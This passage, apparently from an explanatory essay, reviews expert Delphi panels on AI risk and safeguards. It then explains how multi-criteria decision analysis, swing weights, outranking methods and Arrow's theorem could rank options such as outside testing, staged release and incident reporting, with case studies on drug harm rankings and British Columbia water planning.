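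Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description vague. They feared that a more specific one, such as spending a given share of GDP, would anchor panellists on a figure whose practical meaning even experts would find unclear. They accepted that panellists might imagine different policies and that this would add noise. That choice is reasonable for a study meant to rank risks, but it makes the results a poor guide to choosing between safeguards.

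The size of the reductions is also hard to interpret because the largest were mostly in the risks that started highest. The panellists may have thought those risks easier to reduce or assumed that work on them was already under way, or the high figures may have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations.

The project's website describes the findings less carefully than the paper does. MIT lists three implications that "experts point to": stronger controls, rules with enforcement, and international coordination on some risks. The panel never voted on any of these, though some panellists called for regulation in their comments and the responsibility ratings fit that view. The implications are the researchers' conclusions, and they depend on further premises, including that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is intolerable. Many people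 would accept that premise, but it is a value judgement that doesn't follow from the panel's estimates.

### Did the most worried experts volunteer?

Saeri and colleagues suggest that people who are frightened of AI may be more willing to fill in three long surveys about its dangers. They could track responses from 826 experts whom they had invited directly or other participants had recommended, and 163 of these (20%) completed the survey. Other panellists came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, and there is no way to know how many experts saw the form and ignored it. Restricting panellists to their own fields may have made the problem worse, since people often specialise in the dangers that worry them most.

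The researchers respond that generalist forecasters don't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They also say the panel's estimates are consistent with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is weak reassurance, because by that standard a forecast of 1.2% would be consistent with the panel's 12%. The forecasting question they cite is also about a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or $200bn in losses.

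Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that these should be lower because they were for disasters killing around 800 million people. They also cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) do. The choice of panel therefore affects the estimates, but the gap doesn't show which group is right about AI.

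The study allows a partial check on whether specialists exaggerated the importance of their own subjects. Specialists rated the severity of each risk, but all 272 panellists chose their top three concerns from the full list. If specialists did exaggerate, their subjects should rank higher for severity than among the whole panel's concerns. Weapons and power centralisation came near the top of both rankings. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the whole panel's concerns but only twentieth in severity, so its specialists seem to have been less alarmed than everyone else. This is some evidence that specialists don't always overstate the risks in their own field. The check can't rule out that the panel was too worried about everything, because that would raise all the estimates without changing their order.

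The researchers could test this objection directly with fairly little effort by sending a few of the severity questions to a random sample of the 663 invited experts who did not complete the survey, and following up persistently. If those experts gave similar estimates, the objection would be much weaker. Until someone does this, the panel's ranking of risks deserves more trust than its percentages.

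The panel's mix of employers may matter more to its findings on responsibility than its level of worry. Among the panellists who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at the companies building the most advanced AI. The panel assigned most of the work to governments and these companies, though few of its members worked for either. The companies' employees might have agreed with this, but nine people are too few to show whether they did.

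### Panels that rated the measures themselves

Other researchers have asked experts directly about safeguards, with less clear-cut results. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports a Delphi study, begun in 2019, on which measures against AI's ethical and human rights problems deserved priority. The researchers approached 231 experts and received 41, 26 and 43 usable responses in three rounds, the last ending in October 2020.

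In the first round, the panellists named problems and possible remedies, which the researchers expanded into a list of 52 measures. In the second, the panellists rated each measure from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, they chose up to three priorities from the 15 measures with the highest average scores.

The researchers had hoped for at least some general agreement but did not find it. The most popular measure, methods for testing AI systems thoroughly, received 16 votes from 43 respondents. Its supporters differed on who should put it into practice, suggesting "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition". The safety group and the developer in the earlier example could likewise both endorse testing in principle and then disagree about who should do it.

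Stahl and colleagues were most surprised that no legislation reached the top 15. They suggest that "AI" covers too many technologies for experts to agree on remedies, and that the remedies depend on one another. A law may rely on a technical standard, for instance, so choosing between them is artificial.

The scoring method may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The shortlist used the average of each measure's scores for desirability, feasibility and probability, so a measure lost points if panellists doubted it would happen. Suppose they gave a new law 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability, and gave a code of conduct 4 for each. The code would average 4 and the law 3.3, even though the panel wanted the law more. Across all 52 measures, the average score was 3.99 for desirability but only 3.21 for probability, so this could have made a real difference.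 Panellists in the final round could not vote for legislation because it was not on the shortlist. At least 17 of them had not taken part in the ratings that produced the shortlist.

The study is also old. Its last round ended before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and a general law on AI was easier to dismiss as improbable before then.

A later European panel rated desirability and probability separately. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 study of European AI governance that used a policy Delphi, which is designed to bring out disagreement. The researchers invited 203 experts, and 29 took part. Of these, 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and only 12 answered both. The researchers let newcomers join in the second round and did not ask anyone to revise an earlier answer, so the study was closer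 to two linked surveys than to the procedure that Dalkey tested.

Its main finding was that the panellists often wanted policies they did not expect to get. Most of them (86%) considered strong international institutions for governing AI desirable or very desirable, but only 28% thought them likely by the end of the decade. Similarly, 48% favoured severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons, but only 9% thought them likely. There was a similar gap for citizen participation, which also came last when panellists ranked it against other priorities, such as evaluating the safety of advanced models. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may explain its low ranking.

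The single average that Stahl and colleagues used would have hidden these gaps. But a low probability is only a forecast about politics, not evidence that the safeguard would fail if a government adopted it.

The agreement that Ojanen and colleagues report varies in quality. They counted 82% as "high" consensus that severe restrictions on large models were "neutral to unlikely", but half of them had chosen neutral. The panel was clearer about industry self-regulation, with 80% opposed to the EU continuing to rely on it. But only two panellists came from industry in the first round, and only one in the second, when the panel was asked about self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of panellists may have produced greater faith in formal regulation. Their finding that enforcement matters more than clever drafting is better supported. Among the ways to keep the AI Act up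 to date, panellists gave the highest score to sufficient resources for the authorities that enforce it, and companies also benefit when enforcement is predictable.

None of this gives the regulator an estimate of how well a particular safeguard works. A survey published in November 2024 came closer by asking 76 specialists how effective various measures would be against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. But it had only one round, so respondents could not reconsider their answers after learning why others disagreed.

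RAND, where the Delphi method began, has since run a full Delphi on AI policy. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. They were not very optimistic about the feasibility or desirability of most of the measures, and became more sceptical as the rounds went on.

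Panellists may have grown more sceptical because the doubters had better arguments. They may instead have been drawn towards the group's view, as Dalkey's students were, or have been responding to the news, since Donald Trump returned to the White House that January with a very different approach to AI regulation from his predecessor's. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action on catastrophic AI risks was unlikely in the near term. Members of Congress have since introduced or drafted several bills on the most capable models, which makes the panel's view of feasibility look dated, although the bills are still far from becoming law. Opinions about political feasibility can go out of date within months, so a regulator reusing such a panel's work would do better to start with its reasons for thinking that a measure would or wouldn't reduce harm.

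Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate Delphi on how effective and how practical different mitigations are. For the disagreements that remain, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The safety group and the developer could do this for outside testing by running the earlier experiment with planted flaws. They would first agree on how many extra flaws the outside team would have to find for the developer to accept that the testing was worth having.

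## How does multi-criteria analysis turn different priorities into a ranking?

Even if the experiment with planted flaws settled how much risk each safeguard removes, the safety group, the developer and the regulator would still have to decide how much delay that reduction is worth. In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), an analyst asks each party to put a number on this trade-off, then uses those numbers to rank the safeguards.

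### Options, criteria and scores

The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) separates facts from values by giving people different roles. Subject matter experts judge how each option would perform, and should not express preferences while doing so. Decision stakeholders judge how much the differences in performance matter. In the running example, a Delphi panel could serve as the experts, and the three parties would be the stakeholders.

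The analyst begins by listing the options. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding techniques in the sustainability arena*, Gallazzi, Muratori and colleagues (2025) warn that people often neglect this step, and that a project's backers sometimes include contrived alternatives only to justify a choice they have already made.

The parties then agree on criteria, which should describe what they want, not how to get it. "Number of evaluators hired" would be a bad criterion, because hiring evaluators is only one way to reduce harm and outside testing would automatically score highest on it. Suppose the parties settle on harm reduction, short delay and enforceability. The Government Analysis Function would keep financial costs out of the criteria and compare them with the total benefit at the end, so that the results fit with cost-benefit analysis. Delay can stay as a criterion because it is measured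 in weeks and nobody has put a price on it.

Next, the experts estimate how each option performs, and the analyst converts the estimates into scores. The best available option on each criterion gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

| Safeguard | Risk removed | Delay | Harm reduction score | Low cost score | Enforceability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 20% | 10 weeks | 100 | 0 | 0 |
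| Staged release | 16% | 3 weeks | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| Incident reporting | 4% | None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Staged release scores 70 for low cost because it saves seven of the ten weeks that testing would take. Enforceability has no natural unit, so the experts pick the easiest and hardest safeguards to enforce and judge that staged release falls halfway between them.

A safeguard that scores 0 can still be useful. Incident reporting scores 0 for harm reduction but removes 4% of the risk. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a total of 60 doesn't mean that a safeguard is twice as good as one with a total of 30.

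The low cost scores also treat every week of delay as equally bad. If a rival plans to launch next month, the first few weeks of delay might cause most of the harm to the developer. The analyst can check by asking the developer how long a delay would be half as bad as ten weeks. If the answer is three weeks, staged release should score 50 for low cost, not 70.

### Swing weights

A point on one criterion isn't worth the same as a point on another, because moving from 0 to 100 means saving ten weeks on one and removing an extra 16% of the risk on another. Each criterion's swing weight expresses how much that move matters to a stakeholder.

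To find the regulator's weights, the analyst describes an imaginary safeguard with the worst available level on every criterion. It removes 4% of the risk, takes ten weeks and is as hard to enforce as outside testing. The analyst then asks which criterion the regulator would most like to raise to the best available level. Suppose the regulator values the improvements in harm reduction and enforceability equally, and saving ten weeks half as much as either. The analyst rates these improvements, or swings, at 100, 100 and 50, then divides each by their sum to get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

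Each option's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights:

total = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃

Here *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the option's scores on the three criteria, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights, which add up to 1. For the regulator, staged release gets 0.4 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 64. The safety group and the developer go through the same questions and give different answers:

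| Party | Weights (harm reduction, low cost, enforceability) | Outside testing | Staged release | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 70 | 69.5 | 30 |
| Developer | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 20 | 67 | 80 |
| Regulator | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 40 | 64 | 60 |
| Average | 0.43, 0.30, 0.27 | 43 | 67 | 57 |

Each party has a different favourite, so a vote on first choices would end in a three-way tie. With the average weights, staged release ranks first by a clear margin.

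The totals also show what each party would give up by accepting staged release. The safety group would lose half a point, which under its own weights equals about a tenth of a percentage point of risk. Nobody can estimate risk that precisely, so the group has almost no reason to hold out for testing. The developer would lose 13 points, which under its weights equals a little over two weeks of delay. If the delay fell from three weeks to about six days, the developer would value staged release as much as incident reporting. The regulator might therefore win the developer over by promising to approve each stage within a few days.

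The weights also commit each party to a value trade-off, which *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines as how much of one objective would make up for losing some of another. The safety group would accept another week of delay if it removed at least another 0.2% of the risk, the regulator if it removed 0.8%, and the developer if it removed 4.8%. Taken literally, the last figure means the developer would refuse a six-month delay that removed the risk entirely. If the developer finds this absurd, it should revise its weights, or at least admit that they don't hold for such large changes.

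### Why "importance" is not enough

Asking each party how important harm reduction is compared with cost is meaningless, according to Gallazzi and colleagues, unless the party knows how much the options differ on each criterion. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, gives the example of buying a family car. Most buyers consider safety very important, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should have little weight in choosing between them.

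The same thing could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose evaluators get faster, so that outside testing takes two weeks instead of ten and staged release takes about four days instead of three weeks. The scores for low cost are still 0, 70 and 100, but the swing from worst to best is now a fifth as large. If the developer cares as much about each week as before, its weight on cost should fall from 0.6 to about 0.23. Staged release then beats incident reporting by 64 to 62. A developer who had just said that cost was 60% of what mattered would probably give the same answer again, and the analyst would still put incident reporting first, by 80 to 67.

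*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments in which people who rated importance directly ignored how much the options differed. People who gave swing weights took the differences into account, but less than the theory requires. The analyst can check swing weights by asking about trade-offs directly, such as whether the regulator would accept another week of delay to remove another 0.8% of the risk. But trade-off questions have their own bias, since Fischer found that they led people to give more weight to the criterion they cared about most.

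### When adding up the scores misleads

The additive formula is valid only if the criteria have mutual preferential independence, meaning that how much of one criterion a person would trade for another does not depend on the level of any third. The Government Analysis Function treats the phrase "it depends" as a warning sign. For example, the analyst might ask the regulator how much delay it would accept for a given reduction in harm. If the regulator says that depends on whether it can enforce the safeguard, the formula may give the wrong answer.

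The regulator would have a point. Outside testing scores 100 for harm reduction and 0 for enforceability, but a rule that developers evade won't reduce much harm. The parties can fix this by estimating harm reduction at the level of compliance they expect, and using enforceability only for the burden on the regulator. If a third of developers evaded testing but all complied with staged release, testing would remove about 13% of the risk and staged release 16%. These definitions would make testing, the safety group's favourite, worse than staged release on all three criteria, so the parties could drop it without discussing weights.

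Criteria can also overlap. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* that adding up two closely correlated criteria can count the same information twice. If the three criteria in the example had equal weights, incident reporting would beat staged release by 67 to 65. If someone then added "catches dangerous capabilities" as a fourth criterion, with the same scores as harm reduction and the same weight as the others, staged release would win by 67.5 to 50, even though the new criterion adds no information. Correlation alone doesn't prove that two criteria overlap, especially with only three options to compare. The parties should ask whether they would still care about a change in one if the other stayed the same.

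### How firm is the result?

Nobody knows their own weights precisely, so the last step is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the weights and scores to see whether the ranking changes. If the analyst starts from the average weights and changes the weight on harm reduction, keeping the other two in the same proportion to each other, staged release stays first as long as the harm reduction weight is between about 0.34 and 0.71. That range includes the regulator's weight and just includes the safety group's, but not the developer's.

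The scores need the same check. With the average weights, staged release ranks above incident reporting as long as it removes more than about 12% of the risk. The experts estimated 16%, but if they thought the true figure could easily be 10%, further research on staged release would be worthwhile.

A worked example in the Treasury supplement illustrates how easily a ranking can change. Option A first leads option C by 85 to 78.5. C overtakes A by 83 to 82.5 when the weight on one criterion rises from 50% to 60% and the weights on two others fall by five percentage points each. But C's score on another criterion also rises from 40 to 80 between two of the tables, without explanation. Had that score stayed at 40, A would have remained first even with the new weights.

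Instead of choosing one set of weights, an analyst can also try thousands of random sets and count how often each option wins. Campello and colleagues used this method to test the Global AI Index, a ranking of 62 countries by the news organisation Tortoise. For the safeguards compared here, if every set of weights is equally likely, incident reporting wins 57% of the time, staged release 34% and outside testing 9%. These percentages still depend on the choice of criteria. Reporting does well because it is the best option on two of the three criteria. If the parties had split harm reduction into two criteria and left the others alone, testing would have won more often.

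### Pairwise comparison, outranking and screening

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is one of the best-known alternatives to the procedure above. For each pair of criteria, a stakeholder says which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). They then compare each pair of options on each criterion in the same way. Software converts the answers into weights and scores, usually by calculating the principal eigenvector of each table of comparisons, and measures how far the answers contradict one another.

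People find these questions easier, but comparing ten options takes 45 questions for each criterion. Some answers must also contradict each other because the scale stops at 9. A stakeholder who rates harm reduction 5 against enforceability, and enforceability 3 against cost, would have to rate harm reduction 15 against cost to be consistent. Stakeholders using AHP also usually judge the importance of criteria without being told the range of outcomes on each. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found in an experiment that AHP weights responded significantly less to that range than swing weights did.

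Gallazzi and colleagues describe another weakness, called rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Suppose harm reduction and cost are the only criteria and have equal weight. A stakeholder judges outside testing five times as good as incident reporting on harm reduction, and reporting four times as good as testing on cost. In AHP, the scores on each criterion add up to 1, so testing wins by 0.52 to 0.48. If a second testing scheme is added, identical except that another agency runs it, the two schemes split the points for testing, and reporting wins with 0.38 to their 0.31 each. With scores from 0 to 100, adding an identical option would leave the other totals unchanged.

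Outranking methods compare options in pairs instead of giving each one a single total. In the ELECTRE family, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the weight and not much worse on any other. Suppose the regulator requires 60% of the weight and vetoes any option that is more than 50 points behind on some criterion. Staged release outranks outside testing, because it is better on cost and enforceability, which carry 60% of the weight, and only 25 points behind on harm reduction. Incident reporting is also better than staged release on those two criteria, but it is 75 points behind on harm reduction, so the veto applies. Neither outranks the other, and the regulator has to choose between them another way. That is frustrating for a regulator that wants an answer, but it may be less misleading than a ranking based on a lead of 64 to 60.

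PROMETHEE, another outranking method, measures how strongly each option beats the others. In its simplest version, a small lead on a criterion counts as much as a large one. An option's score against a rival is the total weight of the criteria on which it does better minus the total weight of those on which it does worse, and its final score is the average over all rivals. With the regulator's weights, incident reporting scores 0.2, staged release 0 and outside testing −0.2. Reporting therefore comes first, although staged release led in the weighted sum. If leads count in proportion to their size instead, the ranking is the same as in the weighted sum.

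All these methods except ELECTRE with its veto let a large enough gain on one criterion make up for any loss on another. That is a problem for anyone who thinks some things should never be traded away. Suppose a fourth safeguard required developers to read all their users' private messages. A high weight on privacy would make this option less likely to win but could not rule it out.

Under a screening rule, the parties remove unacceptable options before comparing the rest. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes such a rule for uses of AI. Decision-makers first exclude any use that breaches minimum rights, however well it performs otherwise, and then compare the remaining uses on several criteria. The paper is conceptual and does not test the rule in practice.

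Screening can also settle much of a dispute before anyone discusses weights. If the parties require a safeguard to remove at least 10% of the risk, incident reporting drops out, and the developer would choose staged release over testing by 67 to 20. If they require 18%, only testing remains. A threshold should therefore have its own justification, as a right to privacy does. Gallazzi and colleagues add that when decision-makers rely on a minimum standard alone, they tend to choose options that barely meet it, because they get no credit for doing better. The parties can avoid this by also comparing the remaining options on harm reduction, as Ahn's two stages would allow.

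### From three rankings to one

Instead of using weights, the parties could each rank the safeguards and combine the rankings with a voting rule. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no such rule can satisfy five reasonable conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out. The rule must work whatever rankings people submit. It must produce a ranking without cycles, though ties are allowed. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must too. No one person's preferences may always prevail. And the group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

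This last condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, violates it. In the encyclopedia's example, three voters rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. One voter who already preferred A then moves B from second place to last, and A wins by 10 to 9, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. Some theorists think Arrow's conditions are too strong. Maskin (2024) argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that the impossibility disappears if it is suitably modified.

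Majority voting satisfies the independence condition but can produce a cycle, as it did for the earlier committee of three. The MCDA totals don't produce one. Staged release beats testing by two votes to one, because the developer and the regulator both prefer it, and beats reporting by the same margin, because the safety group and the regulator both prefer it.

On every criterion, staged release scores at least as high as the average of the other two options, so no set of weights can put its total below both of theirs. If everyone accepts the same scores, nobody will rank it last. Everyone's preferences then fit the line from light to strict described earlier, which rules out a majority cycle when the number of voters is odd.

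A disagreement about facts could bring the cycle back. Suppose the developer expects monitoring to make staged release the most expensive option, so on low cost it gives testing 40, staged release 0 and reporting 100. With its weights unchanged, it now prefers testing to staged release by 44 to 25, and the three parties end up with the same rankings as the committee and the same cycle. This is a good reason to agree on the facts before voting. Flanigan and Volić (2026) also point out in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, including many that are unrealistic in actual elections.

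MCDA avoids Arrow's result because its totals show how strongly each party prefers one option to another, which rankings do not. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that this information is not enough unless it can be compared between people. Swing weights make different criteria comparable for one person, who can say whether saving ten weeks matters more to them than removing another 16% of the risk. No equivalent question would show whether ten points matter more to the developer than to the safety group.

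Averaging the weights assumes that going from the worst level on every criterion to the best is equally important to all three parties. The developer might object that its survival is at stake, and the safety group might object that other people's lives are. The analyst can't settle this disagreement, but can test how much it affects the ranking. Incident reporting would overtake staged release only if the developer's points counted for more than about 3.3 times as much as each other party's. Outside testing would win only if the safety group's points counted for about 140 times as much. Staged release is therefore a fairly safe choice here, but the result of a closer contest could depend entirely on how much each party counts.

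Some proposals use a formula to set each party's influence. In *The Last Vote* (2025), seven groups, including regulators, affected communities and industry, each submit their own weights for the risks of AI. Each group's influence depends partly on ratings of its expertise and impact. Because the formula is exponential, a group whose combined rating is three points higher gets about 20 times as much influence. Someone has to choose these ratings, and small differences in them could matter more than what the groups say about AI.

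The Government Analysis Function recommends a less mechanical approach, in which stakeholders meet in a workshop and try to agree on weights. If they can't, the analyst can show how the results differ under each stakeholder's weights. Gallazzi and colleagues think people often find it easier to agree on weights than on an option, particularly once they have taken sides. They suggest that even a radical environmentalist may accept that a secure electricity supply is a legitimate aim for a power grid.

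Even with simple averaging, the ranking depends on who takes part. If three more developers joined and gave the same weights as the first, incident reporting would rank first by 68 to 67.

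## How well has multi-criteria analysis handled contested decisions?

MCDA has a mixed record in real disputes, where the parties are rarely as honest with the analyst, or as close to agreement on the estimates, as they are in the safeguard example. How well it works depends a lot on whether the people who score the options are also the people who have to agree.

### Ranking drugs by harm

In 2009, the British government dismissed David Nutt as chair of its advisory council on drugs, and he then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. In 2010, Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published *Drug harms in the UK*, which ranked 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Members of the new committee did most of the scoring in a one-day workshop.

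Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and economic cost. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* describes the scoring, in which the most harmful drug on each criterion got 100 and 0 meant no harm. To set the weights, the committee compared the drugs that had scored 100 on different criteria, which is a form of swing weighting.

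| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol ranked first because of the harm it does to others. It would stay first unless someone cut the weights on those criteria to less than about 38% of what the committee gave them, so the result doesn't depend on small differences in judgement. Heroin and crack are only one point apart, so their order means very little.

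Much of the criticism was about what the scores measured. Alcohol harms many bystanders partly because so many people drink. A health minister deciding where to spend money needs to know the total harm, but a parent worried about a teenager needs to know the risk to each user. Rolles and Measham (2011) objected that the ranking mixed the harm done by drugs with the harm done by drug policy. For example, when a heroin user dies because a dealer sold an unusually strong batch, the illegal market is partly to blame. Nutt and colleagues had accepted in their original paper that an ideal model would separate the two kinds of harm, and had acknowledged that they scored only harms, not benefits.

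Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) rejected basing the legal status of drugs on a harm ranking. Their objection has force because a drug's total harm doesn't tell a government how much of it a ban would prevent. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall replied that policy based on imperfect science was better than policy based on none. That is probably true, but even perfect harm scores wouldn't show what a ban achieves. Rogeberg and colleagues (2018), including Nutt and Phillips, gave a better answer by scoring policies instead of drugs. They compared four regimes, from prohibition to a free market, on 27 criteria, and state control came first for both alcohol and cannabis. The survey of 272 AI experts has the same gap as the original drug study because it ranked dangers, not safeguards.

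The ranking also depends on who does the scoring. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, German addiction experts judged alcohol particularly harmful, along with methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine. In *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments*, German drug users ranked heroin, cocaine and amphetamines highest, with alcohol lower but still among the most harmful substances. Users know the effects first-hand but may play down the risks of the drugs they take.

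No government commissioned the British ranking, and no decision depended on it, but other people have used its scores. *Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance* cites them as evidence that methamphetamine is closer to heroin than to ordinary amphetamine. It also warns that the scores are not sentencing tables and rest partly on subjective weights.

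### Sharing the water in British Columbia

The dispute over British Columbia's dams did involve opposed stakeholders and a real decision. BC Hydro, the province's public electricity company, wanted to send river water through its turbines. Other people wanted the water for salmon, flood control, drinking or recreation. A 1996 report commissioned by the government found that the company had taken more water than its licences allowed in about 33 of the previous 38 years. The province then announced a new water use plan for each of BC Hydro's facilities.

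For each plan, BC Hydro set up a committee that could include residents, environmental groups, businesses, First Nations and government agencies. The members agreed on objectives and gathered evidence on how different flows would affect each objective. They then devised several ways to run the dam, compared the trade-offs and made a recommendation. A provincial official, the water comptroller, made the final decision.

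*Triple Bottom Line and Structured Decision-Making* (2009), a case study that presents BC Hydro as a model, describes how this worked on the Puntledge River. The kayakers' representative first demanded more water in the river. When the committee asked why, it learned that the kayakers cared mostly about the flow during daylight hours from Friday to Sunday, and about knowing it in advance. A trial with kayakers of different abilities showed that many flows were good for kayaking, and that higher ones suited experts but not beginners.

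BC Hydro sometimes had to release water before a storm to prevent flooding. It agreed to announce these releases online and schedule them for weekend days when it could. It also promised one high-flow day each spring, with weeks of notice. The company lost no electricity revenue, and almost 200 boats came to a later kayaking festival.

The committee found an option that spared it from deciding how many kayaking trips were worth a megawatt-hour. The case is therefore better evidence for the early steps of MCDA, in which people define objectives and invent options, than for weights and totals. Those early steps could also help resolve disputes over AI safeguards. A developer that demands "no delay" may mostly want a release date it can announce to customers, and a regulator could offer that by booking testing slots months ahead.

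According to the case study, all but one of the planning processes, at roughly thirty facilities, ended in consensus. That figure is probably too high if consensus means that everyone agreed. The Watershed Watch Salmon Society, a conservation group, reviewed seven of the plans in 2004 and found that several facilities lacked full consensus. On the Bridge River, everyone on the committee supported the 2003 recommendations except the St'at'imc Nation, whose traditional territory includes the dams. It had not taken part in the whole process, and it abstained. The company may have counted the abstention as consensus, but the comptroller did not accept a plan until 2011, after years of negotiation between the company and the St'at'imc.

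There is better evidence that the plans were an improvement. Watershed Watch, which had no obvious reason to praise BC Hydro, found that the plans did not always choose the best flows for fish but were better than what came before. Many offered gains for both fish and power. Water Power Magazine reports that the plan for the Ash River increased power revenue. The magazine also suggests that people may have cooperated more willingly because consensus was a goal but not a requirement.

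Several conditions helped. BC Hydro wanted clear rules after the finding about its licences, so it had a reason to negotiate. The plans covered only how to run the dams, not the damage done by building them, so the parties didn't have to resolve the hardest grievance. They could also try a flow, watch the results and change it later. A regulator can similarly adjust a reporting rule, but a developer that has released a powerful model for download can't take it back. Few other public disputes have been treated as thoroughly, though Britain's radioactive-waste committee combined scoring with public deliberation.

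### How weights and rankings go wrong

A committee can't check weights against observations, as it can a forecast about a river, and people give different weights depending on how the analyst presents the problem. For example, Fischer found that even swing weights respond too little to the range of outcomes.

The level of detail in the criteria can also bias the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people gave part of a problem more total weight when the researchers divided it into more detailed criteria. Suppose the analyst splits harm reduction into "fewer accidents" and "less misuse", and each option scores the same on both. Together the two should receive the 0.4 that the regulator gave to harm reduction. But if the regulator rates each half as highly as it had rated the whole, their combined weight rises to 0.57, and staged release's lead over incident reporting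 grows from 4 points to 24 without any new information.

The drug study may have given some harms extra weight, because it split death, physical damage and mental impairment into two criteria each. But all six criteria cover harms to users, so any extra weight on them would have raised the harm scores of heroin and crack relative to alcohol's.

Rank reversal, which the earlier example showed in AHP, can also affect scores from 0 to 100 if the analyst keeps the old weights after a new option stretches the scale. Suppose someone proposes a licensing scheme that performs exactly like outside testing but takes 40 weeks instead of ten. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the scale for delay, so the score for low cost of staged release, which takes three weeks, rises from 70 to 92.5. With the developer's old weights, staged release overtakes incident reporting by 80.5 to 80. The analyst can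 prevent this by asking for the weights again. If the developer dislikes each week of delay as much as before, its weight on cost rises to 0.86, and reporting leads by 93 to 88.

People who choose without any formal method make a similar mistake. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) offered people two options and then added a third that was clearly worse than one of the two. Adding it made people more likely to choose the option that beat it. Avoiding MCDA therefore doesn't protect a committee from being swayed by irrelevant options.

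Different MCDA methods can also produce different rankings from the same data. *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methodologies* (Banu, Hoseyni and Cordiner, 2025) compares how AHP, PROMETHEE and TOPSIS rank 20 safety recommendations for a hypothetical gas terminal. TOPSIS ranks options by how close they are to an imaginary best option and how far they are from an imaginary worst one. Recommendation 18 came last with AHP, 18th with TOPSIS and first with PROMETHEE.

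AHP, TOPSIS and PROMETHEE disagreed mostly because of the way Banu and colleagues calculated the PROMETHEE scores, so the disagreement is not a strong reason to distrust all three methods. They used only one criterion, risk reduction, so the methods should have given much the same order. But their calculation gave more points for narrower wins, whereas PROMETHEE normally gives a narrow win no more credit than a wide one. Recommendation 18 received 816 points for beating just two of its 19 rivals, the two that TOPSIS ranked below it. Recommendation 1, which AHP and TOPSIS both put first, received only 25 points for beating all 19 of its rivals and finished 12th under PROMETHEE.

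Banu and colleagues call the procedure error-prone and note that PROMETHEE, unlike AHP, has no built-in check. Methods can also disagree without any error in the arithmetic, as when PROMETHEE and the weighted sum ranked different options first for the regulator. But when two methods give wildly different results, the analyst should check the arithmetic before questioning the theory.

### Trials on AI

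MCDA still seems largely untested on the most advanced AI, as Ziosi and colleagues concluded. Most published applications to AI involve invented choices, often in hospitals. In *Axiology and the Evolution of Ethics in the Age of AI* (2025), Sun, Isovic and Dodig-Crnkovic imagine a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems. One uses a lot of patient data and scores 4 out of 4 for accuracy but 2 for privacy. The other uses less and scores 3 for accuracy and 4 for privacy.

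| Setting | Weight on accuracy | Weight on privacy | Accuracy-first system | Privacy-first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Emergency department | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Community health | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The weights are meant to reflect the priorities of physicians (accuracy), patient advocates (privacy) and public health officials (a balance), but no physicians, patients or officials took part. The accuracy-first system wins only once, and it would lose that comparison if the other system's accuracy score were 3.15 instead of 3.

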